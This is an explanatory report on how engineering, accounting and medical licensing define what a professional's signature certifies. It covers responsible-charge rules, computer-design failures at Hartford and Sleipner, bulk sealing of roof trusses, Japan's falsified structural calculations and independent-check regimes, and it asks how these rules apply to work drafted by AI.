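# How Professional Licensing Adapts When Machines Produce the Signed Work

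## What does a professional's signature certify?

A professional licence is a state's permission for its holder, the licensee, to do work that the law closes to everyone else. Engineers, accountants and doctors all need one for at least part of what they do. The usual justification is that clients cannot easily judge the work before they rely on it, and that bad work often hurts people who never hired the professional, such as a building's tenants or a company's investors. In the United States, the power to license belongs to the states. A public body called a licensing board grants, limits and revokes licences.

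Licensing boards are much alike across the three professions. Under the *Model Law* (2023), a template for state statutes from the National Council of Examiners for Engineering and Surveying (NCEES), the governor appoints licensed engineers and surveyors and some members of the public, and licence fees and similar income fund the board. Applicants need an approved engineering degree, five references and normally four years of experience, and must pass two national examinations. Medical boards typically consist of volunteer doctors and members of the public, mostly appointed by governors, according to the *Guide to Medical Regulation in the United States* from the Federation of State Medical Boards (FSMB). A licence belongs to the person who earned it. In North Carolina, the General Assembly's *Chapter 89C* makes the right to practise engineering a personal one, "which shall not be transferable",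 so an engineer cannot lend it to a colleague or sell it with a business.

Licences vary in what they permit. The engineering template covers any service that needs engineering training and could affect public health, safety or welfare. A medical licence is broader still, because states do not license doctors by specialty, so a dermatologist may lawfully read a chest X-ray. Accounting reserves the least work of the three. The *Uniform Accountancy Act* (2025), a model statute by the National Association of State Boards of Accountancy (NASBA) and a membership body for accountants, the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA), reserves to licensees only "attest" work, meaning audits and similar engagements, and "compilations", in which an accountant issues a standard report on financial statements without giving assurance about them. Anyone may keep books, give management advice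 or prepare tax returns. Licensees, called certified public accountants (CPAs), still answer to their board when they do this unreserved work, while unlicensed competitors answer to no accountancy board.

Because each state makes its own laws, the boards of each profession have formed a national federation that drafts common rules. NCEES's member boards vote on changes to the engineering model at annual meetings, and 67 of the 69 boards sent delegates in August 2025 (NCEES, *Minutes and Reference Material*, 2025). A model has no legal force until a legislature or a board enacts it, and states choose which parts to adopt. NASBA (2025) offers the accountancy act for adoption "in whole or in part". Some legislation specifies the edition. The Florida Senate's *SB 160* (2025) defines the Uniform Accountancy Act as the eighth edition, of January 2018, so a newer edition has no effect there until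 the legislature acts again. The medical federation works more loosely, through policies that FSMB's *Public Policy Compendium* presents as guidance. The engineer Kevin O'Beirne knew of no state that had adopted the engineering or architecture model laws in full (O'Beirne, *Responsible Charge an Essential Concept for Design Professionals*, 2024). Anyone who wants to know what a signature means therefore has to look at the law of the state concerned.

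### Four claims behind a signature

Sign-off is a licensee's formal acceptance of responsibility for a piece of work, whether by seal, signature or electronic approval. Engineers sign off with a seal, which is a stamp or electronic mark, while accountants and doctors sign without one.

A reader is likely to assume from a professional's signature that the signer is competent in the subject, directed the work, checked the result and will answer for it if it is wrong. These are separate claims, and a signature can support one without the others. Four documents show how separate they can be: a sealed structural drawing, an auditor's report on a company's accounts, a tax return prepared for a fee, and a radiologist's report on a scan.

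A licence guarantees only roughly that professionals are competent to do the work they sign. NCEES's *Model Rules* (2022) forbid engineers to seal documents on subjects in which they lack competence, but where a board does not license engineers by branch, they have to judge their own limits. Besides a licence, the model accountancy act requires anyone who signs an audit report, or authorises the signature, to meet the competency requirements in professional standards. A radiologist holds the same state licence as a dermatologist, so the evidence of special skill comes from specialty certification and from the hospital that lets the doctor read scans. The signature on a tax return gives the weakest assurance, because in most states a person can prepare returns for money after little more than registering with the Internal Revenue Service (IRS). It proves skill only if the preparer also holds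 some credential, such as a CPA licence.

An engineer who seals a drawing makes the strongest claim to have directed the work, certifying that it was "done by the licensee or under the responsible charge of the licensee". The NCEES rules set conditions for that phrase: the client must have made the request to the licensee or the licensee's firm, and the licensee must have supervised the preparation, contributed before the document was complete, reviewed the final version, and had the authority to make any necessary changes and made them. An auditor makes no such claim about the accounts. Under *AS 3101*, the reporting standard of the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which oversees the audits of listed companies, the auditor's report must state that the company's management is responsible for the financial statements. The auditor directs the audit and must stay independent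 of the company. Radiologists seldom take the images themselves, and in teaching hospitals a resident, a doctor still in specialist training, often drafts the report that a senior radiologist signs. A tax preparer controls the calculation, but the client supplies the facts.

Of these signed documents, the audit report is the most explicit about how much was checked. The auditor must describe the aim as "reasonable assurance" and disclose that the audit examined evidence "on a test basis", so readers know that nobody looked at every transaction. A seal certifies a review of the final document, with no such allowance for sampling. A patient would take a radiologist's signature to mean that the radiologist looked at the images, but the signature doesn't show how long or how carefully. Paid preparers declare that a tax return is correct based on what they know, and they can ordinarily rely on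 the client's figures without asking for proof unless something looks wrong.

Only the last claim, that somebody will answer for the work, applies to all four documents, and who answers varies. Engineers answer by name for each sheet, and when several of them seal one page, a note must mark which subject each is responsible for. The audit firm signs the audit report and may choose whether to print the name of the engagement partner, the individual in charge. For reports issued since 31 January 2017, however, it must name that partner on a separate public filing called Form AP, according to the Center for Audit Quality, an industry body (CAQ (2016)). Taxpayers sign their own returns under penalty of perjury and still owe any tax that the preparer got wrong, while the preparer faces separate IRS penalties. The radiologist answers to the medical board and, if a patient sues, to a court, often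 with the hospital as a second defendant.

A person can sincerely promise to answer for work they neither directed nor checked, so a rule that demands only accountability is easy to satisfy. Engineering boards have therefore put most of their effort into defining how much control an engineer must have over the work before sealing it.

### Responsible charge in California and North Carolina

Responsible charge is the degree of control a licensee must have over engineering work before sealing it. The NCEES model statute defines it as "direct control and personal supervision", which does not settle whether an engineer may get involved late and then approve the work. California and North Carolina differ on this.

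California's definition of responsible charge dates from 1977 and took its present form in 2005. *Board Rules and Regulations Relating to the Practices of Professional Engineering* (2023), from the state's Board for Professional Engineers, Land Surveyors, and Geologists (BPELSG), defines the engineer in responsible charge as one who "makes or reviews and approves" the engineering decisions, including the choice of alternatives to investigate, design standards and materials. The engineer must approve these decisions before they are implemented, and must judge whether other people's criteria or recommendations apply before using them. As a test of responsible charge, the signer must be able to answer questions from competent licensees in the same branch, in enough detail "to leave little question" about the signer's technical knowledge of the work. The engineer has only to show that he or she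 made or approved the decisions and knew enough to do so.

North Carolina requires licensees to be involved in the work as well as to understand it. Under the North Carolina Administrative Code's *Rules of Professional Conduct*, the licensee must have and use the authority to approve, change or reject the work, both while it is under way and at the end, and must stay in contact with the people doing it and direct them "throughout the development of the work". Licensees must also know the scope and limitations of the job, be able to answer questions about the decisions, and accept full responsibility. They bear the burden of proof and must keep the calculations, drawings and other records needed to meet it.

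Until May 2024, the state let engineers take responsible charge only of work by their own employees. The board then dropped that restriction, extending the rule to subcontractors, and its lawyer argued that the duties had grown heavier in exchange (Tripp (2024), in *Board Amends Rule Expanding Scope of Responsible Charge*). Tripp also reprinted ten questions by former board member Stacey Smith that engineers can use to test themselves, including whether they were involved from start to finish, whether they trained the people who did the work, and whether they are familiar with those people's abilities and methods.

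Suppose an unlicensed designer at another company spends three weeks designing a retaining wall and sends the finished calculations to a licensed engineer. The engineer studies them for two days, corrects two errors and can explain every choice in the design. In California she has a fair case for sealing it, because she reviewed and approved the decisions before anyone built the wall and could pass the questioning. A sceptical board might say the decisions were already "implemented" once the designer had carried them into the drawings, and California's wording does not settle the point. In North Carolina, sealing it would probably break the rules, because she did not direct the work while it was in progress.

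Other authorities also disagree about whether reviewing finished work is enough to justify signing it. O'Beirne quotes the National Society of Professional Engineers' position that reviewing documents after they are prepared, without taking part in the design, does not amount to responsible charge. Virginia requires professionals to critically examine other people's work both during and after its preparation. But a Maryland appeals court held in 1997 that an architect who reviews and approves a drawing may stamp it without having supervised every part.

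The case for the stricter view is that a late reviewer doesn't see the discarded choices, and that tired or busy people approve finished work too readily. O'Beirne mentions an architect who sealed the documents for five to ten projects a week and doubts that anyone could properly be in charge of so many. The case against it is that the public needs a signer who understands the design, and California tests that understanding directly by questioning the signer, whereas attendance is only a sign of it. The choice between the two views depends largely on whether a person can gain that understanding from the finished product alone. Both states also wrote their tests with human assistants in mind. California's statute, BPELSG's *Professional Engineers Act*, defines a subordinate as "any person who assists" an engineer, and the question of how well a licensee trained the staff doesn't apply when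 a machine did the drafting in an hour.

### Discipline, negligence and product approval

When signed work goes wrong, three different systems may take an interest, and news reports often run them together.

The licensing board handles discipline, which concerns the professional's licence. It can reprimand, fine, suspend or revoke, and it can order retraining, whether or not anyone was harmed. An engineer who seals a stranger's drawing breaks the rule even if the drawing is sound. The grounds for discipline vary by profession. The model accountancy act lists fraud, gross negligence and violations of professional standards, among others, while California's engineering board can act on ordinary negligence. Caseloads are modest. North Carolina had 41,369 licensees in December 2025, firms included, and its board handled 164 cases in the 2025 fiscal year, 35 per cent of them against people with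 no licence (Evans (2026), in *Rules of Professional Conduct*).

To win damages for negligence, the person who suffered the loss must show that the professional owed them a duty, fell below the standard of care, and thereby caused the loss. The standard of care is what a reasonably careful member of the profession would have done, and courts usually learn it from other members who testify as experts. California's board applies a very similar standard, the care that licensees in good standing ordinarily exercise in like cases, but only in its own investigations. The state also separates the two systems in its definition of responsible charge, which does not refer to financial liability (California Code of Regulations, *Responsible Charge*). An engineer can therefore lose a lawsuit or a licence without losing the other. Employers usually cover the legal costs and damages of staff who acted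 in good faith, O'Beirne notes, but they cannot protect them from the board.

Product approval applies regardless of who uses the product. The federal Food and Drug Administration (FDA) decides whether a manufacturer may sell a medical device, including software that reads images, for a stated purpose. Most such software receives "clearance", which requires the manufacturer to show that the product is substantially equivalent to one already on sale. The FDA does not license doctors, and its decision does not certify any individual result.

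If a program that marks suspected tumours on mammograms misses one and the radiologist signs a normal report, the FDA would look at whether the program performs across many patients as the manufacturer promised. The medical board would look at whether the doctor is fit to go on practising. A court would look at whether a careful radiologist would have seen the tumour and whether the delayed diagnosis harmed the patient. The manufacturer could keep its clearance while the doctor pays damages.

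It is harder to establish how much of the work professionals sign is now drafted by AI. In his 2026 presentation to licensees, Evans, the North Carolina board's assistant executive director, gave exact counts of licensees and cases but none of AI-drafted documents. He devoted nine of his 46 slides to AI, and in them instructed licensees that they must be able to reproduce the work without it.

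## How did engineering boards treat drawings and calculations made by computer?

Computers were doing part of engineers' signed work decades before AI could draft a report. The profession treated software as a tool and held the engineer who sealed the work responsible for whatever the software produced. Some licensing boards wrote this into their rules. The National Society of Professional Engineers (NSPE), a membership organisation, developed the position in opinions from its Board of Ethical Review, which applies the society's code of ethics to short anonymous cases. These opinions cannot take away anyone's licence, but they explain the reasoning more fully than the rules do.

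The leading opinion on computers grew out of a dispute about supervising staff. In Case 86-2, the ethics board considered a chief engineer who sealed plans that others in his large firm had prepared. He helped set the design requirements and answered technical questions, but he had too many projects to check each design in detail, and he trusted the people he had hired. The board found it unethical for him to seal the plans. It read "direction" and "control" in the code so literally that an engineer would have had to do all the work behind a drawing before sealing it. Many engineers objected that firms did not operate that way.

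NSPE's ethics board relaxed its standard in Case 90-6, *Use Of Cadd System*, its first opinion on computerised design. One engineer in the case sealed documents he had prepared on a computer-aided drafting and design system. Another sealed documents that others had produced on one under his direction. The board concluded that both acted ethically, provided that they had checked and reviewed the plans "in some detail". It said it would now judge the chief engineer of Case 86-2 by the same test, because a code of ethics should not set an impossible standard. He might well have failed that test too, since he had made no detailed check.

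The ethics board required the same review whether the work came from a drafter with a pencil or from a program. It regarded plain computer drafting as an improved pencil, but it thought that systems which also did design could become a crutch. Engineers might be tempted to adopt a solution they did not fully understand because the system had been reliable before. The board named artificial intelligence as the next step, and said engineers should know the technology's limits and keep control of the work. NSPE has since adopted the stricter position described earlier. Its statement on responsible charge, revised in 2019, requires involvement "from conception to completion".

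Case 98-3, NSPE's *Use Of CD-ROM For Highway Design*, dealt with competence. A chemical engineer with no experience of designing buildings or roads received an advertisement for a CD-ROM of standard designs, which promised that even someone who had never designed a highway could do it by pointing and clicking. He bought it and began to offer design and construction services. The ethics board called this unethical and compared the product to a diploma mill, because the engineer was in effect "self-certifying" his competence. The software hardly affected the result, because four years earlier the board had objected to a chemical engineer designing foundations without a CD-ROM. The new point in Case 98-3 was that a tool cannot supply competence its user lacks. The board had both opinions to build on when it considered AI in Case 24-2.

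Florida made the principle binding in the Florida Administrative Code's *Use of Computer Software and Hardware* (1993), under which an engineer is "responsible for the results generated by any computer software and hardware" used in providing engineering services. The rule contains little else. It makes no exception for bugs in commercial programs and does not explain how to test such programs. A companion rule covers delegated work, the specialist parts of a design that a project's main engineer hands to another engineer. It accepts computer printouts in place of manual calculations only if they come with enough of the assumptions, inputs and outputs for someone to evaluate them, and the delegated engineer must seal that information (Florida Administrative Code, 1993).

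Florida's engineering board has recently revised dozens of its rules, including the one on delegated work. The board's *Recent Updates to Florida Engineering Rules* (2026), which covers May 2024 to October 2026, lists no change to the sentence on software. That sentence dates from 1993 and still applies to a Florida engineer who uses a language model to size a beam. Zana Raybon, the board's executive director, wrote in October 2025 that regulators were only beginning to study AI's effect on the profession.

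### Hartford and Sleipner

Making the signer responsible protects the public only if the signer can tell when the computer is wrong. In two well-documented failures, the engineers did not discover that the computer was wrong, though they could have done so with little effort.

The Hartford Civic Center in Connecticut had a space-frame roof, a deep lattice of steel bars measuring about 91 by 110 m. Four legs held it 25 m above the arena floor. The engineers proposed an unusual design to save money and relied on advanced computer analysis to confirm it was safe, according to *Another Look at Hartford Civic Center Coliseum Collapse* (Martin and Delatte, 2001).

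The problem was in the top layer of bars, which the weight of the roof compressed lengthwise. A slender bar under compression tends to buckle sideways, and by the standard formula its resistance falls with the square of its unsupported length. These bars were 9.14 m long, and a brace at the midpoint was supposed to reduce the unsupported length to 4.57 m. Engineers Ireland's *Hartford stadium collapse* reports that the designer and the software both used the shorter length. But along the edges of the roof, the braces lay in the same sloping plane as the bars, so they could hold a bar in only one direction. In the other direction, the bar was free to bend over its full length, with roughly a quarter of the buckling resistance the designer had counted on.

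The computer analysis could not show this because the designers had left the braces out of the model. Lev Zetlin Associates, the investigators hired after the collapse, found that the model contained only the main bars and diagonals and carried the roof load only at the main joints. They concluded that the designers would have seen the instability if the model had included the intermediate bars and the loads at the midpoints. The American Society of Civil Engineers (ASCE, 2020) likewise lists the simplified model among the lessons of the case. The designers had also put the frame's weight at 18 pounds per square foot when it was 23. The investigators calculated that the worst-placed bars were overloaded by 852 per cent.

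Measurements of the roof did not match the computer analysis five years before the collapse. Inspectors reported excessive sagging while the frame was still on the ground. Once in position, the frame had sunk twice as far as the computer predicted. The engineers replied that such differences between theory and practice were to be expected. A subcontractor then found that the outer panels would not fit the distorted frame, and the project manager told him to deal with it or be responsible for the delay. In 1974 a member of the public complained about the visible sag, and the engineers and the contractor reassured the city. The roof collapsed under snow at 4:19 a.m. on 18 January 1978, a few hours after some 5,000 basketball fans had gone home, and nobody was hurt.

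Experts disagreed about how the failure began. A second firm, Loomis and Loomis, agreed that there were gross design errors but thought the bars had twisted before they bent. A consultant working for the architect's insurer blamed a weld at the scoreboard, and the designers disputed the Zetlin report. The parties settled out of court six years later, so no judge ruled on an engineer's duty to the public when relying on a program. However the failure began, the measured sag should have led the designers to recheck their assumptions. They were responsible for the design but trusted the computer anyway.

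Sleipner A was a Norwegian gas platform designed to stand on a hollow concrete base. In August 1991 its builders were lowering the base in a fjord by letting water into it, so that they could float the deck over the top. About 5 m short of the planned depth, people on board heard a loud noise from one of the shafts, and water came in faster than the pumps could remove it. The base sank in about 18 minutes, according to Barry, and boats rescued all 14 people. It broke up on the seabed 220 m down, with a shock that registered 3.0 on the Richter scale, and the loss came to about $700 million, according to an extract from the accident report by the Norwegian research institute SINTEF.

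The Sleipner platform's base consisted of 24 round cells. Where three of them met, they left a triangular gap called a tricell, and the sea pressed on its walls. Designers had analysed the whole structure by the finite-element method, in which a program divides a structure into small blocks and calculates how each one deforms. Statoil, the platform's operator, found that they had used 23,000 blocks and that errors in the analysis had left the tricells underdesigned (Oil & Gas Journal, *Statoil Cites Design Errors in Sleipner Structure Loss*). The analysis understated the shear force, the sideways force that acts to slice the wall off at its supports, by 47 per cent according to SINTEF and by about 45 per cent according to *The Sleipner Incident* (2016), an exercise published by NAFEMS, an engineering simulation association.

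NAFEMS shows how an engineer could have found the right figure by hand. Treat a horizontal strip of tricell wall, 1 m high, as a beam spanning 5 m between two solid corners, with water pressing evenly along it. If the pressure is p, the total force on the strip is 5p. The arrangement is symmetrical, so each corner must carry exactly half:

V = pL/2 = 5p/2 = 2.5p

The stiffness of the concrete and the way the corners bend make no difference. An analysis that is 45 per cent too low gives only about 1.4p at each corner.

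Suppose the water outside a wall stands 60 m higher than the water inside. The pressure difference is then about 600 kilonewtons per square metre, and the strip must resist 3,000 kilonewtons, 1,500 at each corner. The faulty analysis would put about 825 at each corner, or 1,650 together, leaving about 1,350 kilonewtons of water load, the weight of about 135 tonnes, unsupported. Anyone who added the two corner forces and compared the total with the load would have seen that they did not balance.

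A program's output can contain both the right answer and a wrong one. Finite-element programs calculate stresses block by block, and unless the blocks are very small, these stresses may not balance the load. When NAFEMS modelled a tricell, the forces at the corners of the blocks gave the correct value, 2.5p, exactly. With large blocks, adding up the stresses gave a shear force in the wrong direction on one side of the critical section, and the results still varied by about 20 per cent with the smallest blocks. An engineer who had not already worked out 2.5p would have had no good reason to prefer one set of numbers to the other.

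According to NAFEMS, the original designers apparently did not make the hand check, but the replacement platform was designed with such calculations. The check might not have prevented the failure by itself. *Lessons to be Learned from the Sleipner Accident* (1997) attributes the accident to two simultaneous errors, the analysis and an unfortunate arrangement of the steel reinforcement. Statoil's inquiry also found that nobody had designed the tricell joint separately, so it had only the same shear reinforcement as the walls. Canadian Consulting Engineer's *Failure of an Offshore Platform* describes wall ties that stopped just below the point of failure, and a bar across the joint only about a metre long. With the correct shear force, the designers would have known that the joint needed more steel, but they would still have had to put it in the right place.

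At Hartford, a tape measurement gave warning of the error, and at Sleipner one line of arithmetic would have done so. An engineer could make either check without repeating the computer's work, but had to have a rough idea of the answer from another source and be willing to believe it over the printout.

### Taking over another engineer's design

The ethics opinions and Florida's software rule assume that the signer ran the program or directed the people who did. Engineers also seal designs that someone else has already finished, and Alabama has an unusually specific rule for this.

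Under the Alabama Administrative Code's *Seal On Documents*, a "successor licensee" may take responsible charge of existing work in three situations: the original engineer is unavailable to complete it, the work adapts a standard design to a particular site, or an engineer licensed elsewhere has sealed the plans. The successor must redo all the professional services, which means building a complete design file with the design criteria, calculations and building code research, and making any necessary changes. The successor need not redo non-professional work, such as drafting, but it must accurately reflect the successor's own work. The successor must prove all this if the board asks.

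In Alabama, a two-day review like the one in the retaining-wall example would not count as taking over the design, even if a licensed colleague had produced the original. The engineer would have to do her own calculations, and could keep the drawings if they matched her results.

So Alabama allows an engineer to become involved late in a design, but not to rely on the thinking already done. Applied to a design package drafted by AI, the same approach would save the engineer little beyond the drafting, which would remove much of the reason for using AI to do the design. As written, however, the rule does not cover that case. Two of its three situations start from another licensee's work, and the third, standard plans, does not include a new AI design for a single site.

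### Roof trusses sealed in bulk

Most American engineers who worry about rubber-stamping have an opinion about roof trusses, the triangular timber frames that hold up the roofs of houses and small commercial buildings. Factories assemble them from lumber joined by toothed metal plates. The plate companies supply the factories with design software and, where local rules require a seal, with engineers. By 2004 this was a $10 billion industry, according to *Truss Technician vs. Engineer* (Dexter, 2004).

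At the factory, a technician with no engineering licence enters the spans, loads and shapes, and the software produces a preliminary design in seconds. If the job needs a seal, the technician sends it electronically to an engineer at the plate company. In its *Open Letter to Our Valued Customers* (2025), MiTek, one of the largest plate companies, says that the engineer does not receive the technician's design. According to the letter, the software extracts only the parameters the technician typed in and loads them into MiTek's computers, where its engineers run the design "from scratch" with lumber and plate values that they control. Dexter described the process in nearly the same words 21 years earlier.

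MiTek explains why the description matters. An engineer who seals a design prepared outside his or her responsible charge is "plan stamping", which is illegal, and the factory could face a charge of practising engineering without a licence. Running the design again makes the engineer its preparer. It also prevents anyone at the factory from entering a stronger grade of lumber than the engineer's settings allow. But the same parameters go into the same kind of program, so the second run won't catch a wrong span or load.

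Truss technicians describe something closer to a review. In *Truss design misconceptions*, a discussion on the engineering forum Eng-Tips, a designer who had worked in truss plants since 1984 wrote that the plate company's engineer either approves his designs or tells him what to change, but never sees the building's plans and usually does not know where the job is. About 95 per cent of his trusses needed no seal because he worked in a rural area.

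Figures on how many designs truss engineers review are scarce. In the forum discussion *Pre-Manufactured Truss Engineers*, a man who had entered the business in 1973 said that they review hundreds a day, sometimes 300 to 500, whereas his office had managed about three a day by hand. At 400 designs in an eight-hour day, each would get 72 seconds. This is one person's recollection, but other details fit with it. Another contributor had turned down an offer of $20 a job to seal a manufacturer's calculations, and the supplier Simpson Strong-Tie promises sealed designs within 12 business hours through its *Component Review* service.

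Sealing hundreds of drawings separately would take hours, so regulators let one seal cover many. The 2003 version of Florida's rule allows a truss engineer to seal a single cover or index sheet instead of every drawing. The Florida Administrative Code's *Design of Structures Utilizing Prefabricated Wood Trusses* requires that sheet to identify the engineer, the project, the building code and loads, every drawing in the set, and any computer program used. In SBC Magazine's *TPI/WTCA Letter on FBPE Implementation* (2003), the trade associations welcomed the end of "endless stamping" and argued that engineers could spend the time on design. The 2024 International Building Code has a similar exception, which Butler quotes in a proposal to amend the code. Florida's board amended its truss rule again in August 2026.

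The harder argument was over how much the seal covered. Florida's board held that if the truss engineer was the only engineer on a job, that engineer also had to answer for how the roof's weight travelled into the structure below. North Carolina's board said much the same about engineers who sealed a placement plan, the drawing that shows where each truss goes. *Solidarity & Sealed Placement Plans* (Grundahl, 2003) recounts, from the industry's side, how the industry resisted in both states. In North Carolina it negotiated a printed statement limiting the engineer's responsibility to the individual trusses, with a structural engineer required wherever a truss would press on its support with more than 2,860 pounds. In Florida it joined the home builders in a legal challenge, and the board settled on a rule that Grundahl said exactly matched how the industry already worked, so established practice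 changed the rule much as it had in Case 90-6.

The resulting seal is narrow in scope. A cover sheet that MiTek (2025) issued for a Missouri job certifies that the engineer is licensed there and that the trusses meet the national truss standard, based on parameters that others supplied. Another firm, DrJ Engineering, states on its sheet that it relies on the accuracy and completeness of the information it receives. If a building has its own structural engineer, that engineer can check the loads, but on a house with no other engineer, there may be no licensee responsible for their accuracy.

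In STRUCTURE magazine's *Improving the Practice of Residential Wood Truss Roof Systems*, an engineer describes finding an error of this kind. A technician had chosen the wrong type of connecting truss, which put a load in the wrong place and would have left the main trusses far too weak. The manufacturer first said the design was correct because an engineer had stamped it. The truss engineer saw the problem as soon as someone explained it to him. He had designed the trusses for the load location he was given, and nothing in his part of the process would have shown him the mistake.

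In the same forum discussion that produced the figure of 300 to 500 a day, Garth Dreger, an Arizona engineer who had sealed trusses for more than 16 years, said he ran his own set of truss designs, with his own calculations, through each new version of the program before he trusted it. On individual jobs he then checked that the program could handle the truss and that the technician had entered any special loads correctly. He was combining system approval, which tests the process that makes the designs, with a quick item review of each one. This was his own habit. Florida's 2003 rule requires the cover sheet to name the program, but not to state whether anyone has tested it.

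## When must a second professional check the work?

In most American states, a structural design needs only one engineer's seal. The rules on responsible charge apply to that engineer but do not require anyone else to look for mistakes. Some governments therefore also require an independent check, which is a review by a second qualified person who did not produce the work. Many breast-screening programmes similarly have two radiologists read each mammogram.

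A government that wants a second professional to check designs must decide which designs need a check, who chooses and pays the checker, and how much of the work the checker must redo. Japan already required these checks in 2005, when it discovered that falsified designs had been passing them for years.

### Japan's falsified calculations

In November 2005 Japan's building ministry announced that the architect Hidetsugu Aneha had falsified structural calculations to make weak buildings appear able to withstand earthquakes. Japanese designers prepared these calculations by computer, and the state certified the programs they used so that inspectors would not have to recheck the arithmetic. But a certified program calculates from whatever loads the user enters, and a user can alter the printout afterwards.

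The inspectors were often private companies. Local governments approved all building applications until a 1998 change in the law let companies do it too. A construction official quoted in The Japan Times' *Data scam on quake resistance shakes the nation* said the companies' selling point was speed. In fiscal 2004, according to The Japan Times, 122 private agencies checked some 420,000 designs and local governments checked about 330,000. The private agencies averaged roughly 3,400 designs each that year, or 14 every working day.

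One of these companies, eHomes, was paid to check Aneha's work and repeatedly approved designs with forged or flawed numbers, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Architect Jolts Trust in Japan Quake Safety*. eHomes found these problems later, when it audited its own approvals. The evidence was already in its files, so the first inspections failed because nobody looked closely enough.

Aneha told officials that three construction companies shared responsibility because they had ordered him to use less reinforcing steel or lose their business. Company officials denied in parliament that they had pressured him, though the head of one company later admitted asking for fewer bars, "within the boundary of the law".

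The ministry's count of affected buildings changed as it investigated. In mid-December 2005 its officials believed that Aneha had worked on 208 buildings and faked the data for at least 71 (Dawn's *Quake-proofing scam outrages Japan* (2005)). Building Design+Construction reported another ministry count of 78 hotels and condominium buildings in 17 prefectures. Four buildings in Tokyo had only 26 to 33 per cent of the required strength, and the ministry thought they might collapse in an earthquake that would only crack the walls of a sound building. The authorities also rechecked 103 other buildings that private agencies had approved and 389 condominium buildings across the country, according to NILIM, a state research institute for land and infrastructure.

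The criminal case covered only six buildings. Aneha's five-year prison sentence, which was also for lying to a parliamentary committee about how the falsification began, became final in February 2008 (The Japan Times' *Aneha's five-year sentence confirmed* (2008)). Prosecutors had indicted six people. Four of the others had already been convicted, but Aneha was the first to face prison.

In 2006 the ministry sent parliament a bill to amend the building law, and changes to the law on architects followed. The central reform was a second review of the structural calculations, in addition to the ordinary inspection. NILIM's list of reforms also includes a new licence, the first-class structural design architect, and a review of the system for certifying programs. MJD, a Japanese architecture firm, also lists compulsory inspections during the construction of apartment buildings with three or more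 floors, and a ban on architects lending their names to other people's work. The ministry's plan (MLIT) included heavier penalties and longer retention of drawings.

Building starts fell when the stricter approval process took effect in June 2007. The Tokyo Reporter's *Architect Aneha shaking construction industry* blamed the new rules for stalling the whole economy, which seems too much to attribute to one permit procedure. But if a second specialist must approve the calculations for every large building before work starts, the supply of specialists limits how fast the country can build.

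### Which designs need a second check

Connecticut requires an independent structural review of any structure that reaches any of several size limits, including four storeys, a height of 60 feet, a clear span of 150 feet or an occupancy of 1,000 people, according to the statute text in Justia's *"Threshold limit" defined* (2011). Counsel Stack's *"Threshold limit" defined* (2026) gives the same limits.

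In an *Attorney General's Opinion* (1990), Connecticut's Attorney General, Clarine Nardi Riddle, attributed this law only to L'Ambiance Plaza, a 16-storey building in Bridgeport that collapsed during construction in April 1987 and killed 28 workers. Ratay (2011), in *Changes in Codes, Standards and Practices Following Structural Failures*, also credits two other Connecticut disasters, the Hartford roof and the Mianus River Bridge. The dates support Riddle's account, since the legislature acted in 1988, one year after Bridgeport and ten years after Hartford.

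Hartford's direct effect was on voluntary practice. In 1981 an American Institute of Architects panel studied the safety of long-span buildings and concluded that independent design reviews should not be mandatory, but its work and similar efforts made peer review common on large projects, according to Ratay. The Hartford arena held crowds of thousands, so it would certainly have needed a review under the later law.

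The United Kingdom sets the level of checking for a highway structure by its difficulty as well as its size. It introduced check certificates in the 1970s, after a series of bridge failures around the world (Designing Buildings' *Design and Check Certificates*). National Highways' *Technical approval of highway structures* (2025), since replaced, defines four categories. Categories 0 and 1 cover simple structures, such as a single span of less than 20 m that isn't sharply skewed, and another engineer from the same team may check them. Category 2 needs a separate check team, which may belong to the same organisation. Category 3 needs a team from another organisation and includes spans over 50 m, movable bridges and any complex structure with an unconventional design. A design that departs from the published standards usually moves up to category 2, even if it is small.

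British Columbia requires a review of almost every structural design before construction. Engineers and Geoscientists BC's *Guide to the Standard for Documented Independent Review of Structural Designs* (2023) exempts mainly conventional one- and two-family houses. A colleague at the same firm may review a familiar kind of structure with well-understood problems. Unusual designs generally need a reviewer from outside the firm, as do designs by firms without experience of that type of structure. Engineers who work alone always need an outside reviewer.

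In Bavaria, a stronger qualification for the first signer partly replaces a second professional's check on smaller buildings. These buildings do not always get a check, so the law requires a specially qualified person to prepare their stability calculations (Bavarian state government, 2013).

Suppose the retaining wall from the earlier example is 3 m high and stands beside a road. Connecticut would require no review, because the wall is far below every limit. In the United Kingdom it would fall into category 1, so a colleague of the designer could check it. British Columbia would require a documented review, which a colleague could probably do too. Bavaria might require no check if the designer had the extra qualification. In all four places, the requirements would be the same whether the wall was designed by hand or by AI.

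The German state of Bremen has a rule for the problem that American truss engineers negotiated over. When a manufacturer supplies building parts with its own calculations, the building's qualified designer must check those calculations and take responsibility for the whole. If the designer refuses, the exemption from checking no longer applies, and a state-recognised engineer must examine both the manufacturer's calculations and the designer's own (State of Bremen, 2010). British Columbia's rule is milder. The engineer responsible for a repeated component, such as a wooden truss, must have a typical design reviewed at the start and again at intervals, but need not have each component reviewed. This comes close to system approval, although the review covers the design and not the software that produced it.

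### Who chooses the checker, and who pays

The Japanese inspection companies depended on the people whose designs they inspected, and they competed on speed. In the other systems, the designer's influence over the checker varies.

British Columbia leaves the most to the engineer responsible for the design, who assesses the risk, decides whether an outside reviewer is necessary, and records the reasons. Payment is arranged privately. One engineer who works alone there swaps reviews with a distant colleague, for no more than 500 Canadian dollars on most simple projects, and lists the review as a separate item in his fee proposals. This is cheap, but two people who regularly review each other's work have some reason to be lenient. The regulator does require the reviewer to keep a record for ten years and give it to the building authority on request.

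For the most complex British structures, the designer proposes a checker and the highway authority decides whether that organisation has enough experience. If the designer and checker cannot settle a disagreement, they must tell the authority immediately. Connecticut's original 1988 law had the local building official hire the consultant. A 1989 amendment made the building's owner pay instead of the municipality, but the official can still draw up a list of approved consultants.

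Germany's checking engineers are the most independent of the designer. In Bavaria they act for the building authority and work under the supervision of the state ministry, according to the Bavarian state government. A second group of recognised experts does similar checks for owners. Official schedules set the checking engineers' fees, with a separate schedule for road structures (Bavarian state government), so a designer cannot look for a cheaper or more lenient checker. The drawback is that the state has to recognise, commission and supervise the checkers.

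How strict a checker is probably depends less on who pays than on who can give the next job to someone else. Owners ultimately pay for checking in most systems, but a checker can still be strict as long as the owner cannot replace them for it.

### What the checker has to redo

A check could mean reading the drawings or designing the structure a second time. The Attorney General's office interpreted Connecticut's 1988 act as requiring a review of compliance with every part of the building code, including electrical and mechanical systems. Within a year the legislature had limited the review to the structural plans, and only as far as necessary to assure the stability of the main supports. The same amendment removed the reviewer's duty to inspect the site, even though a collapse during construction had prompted the law.

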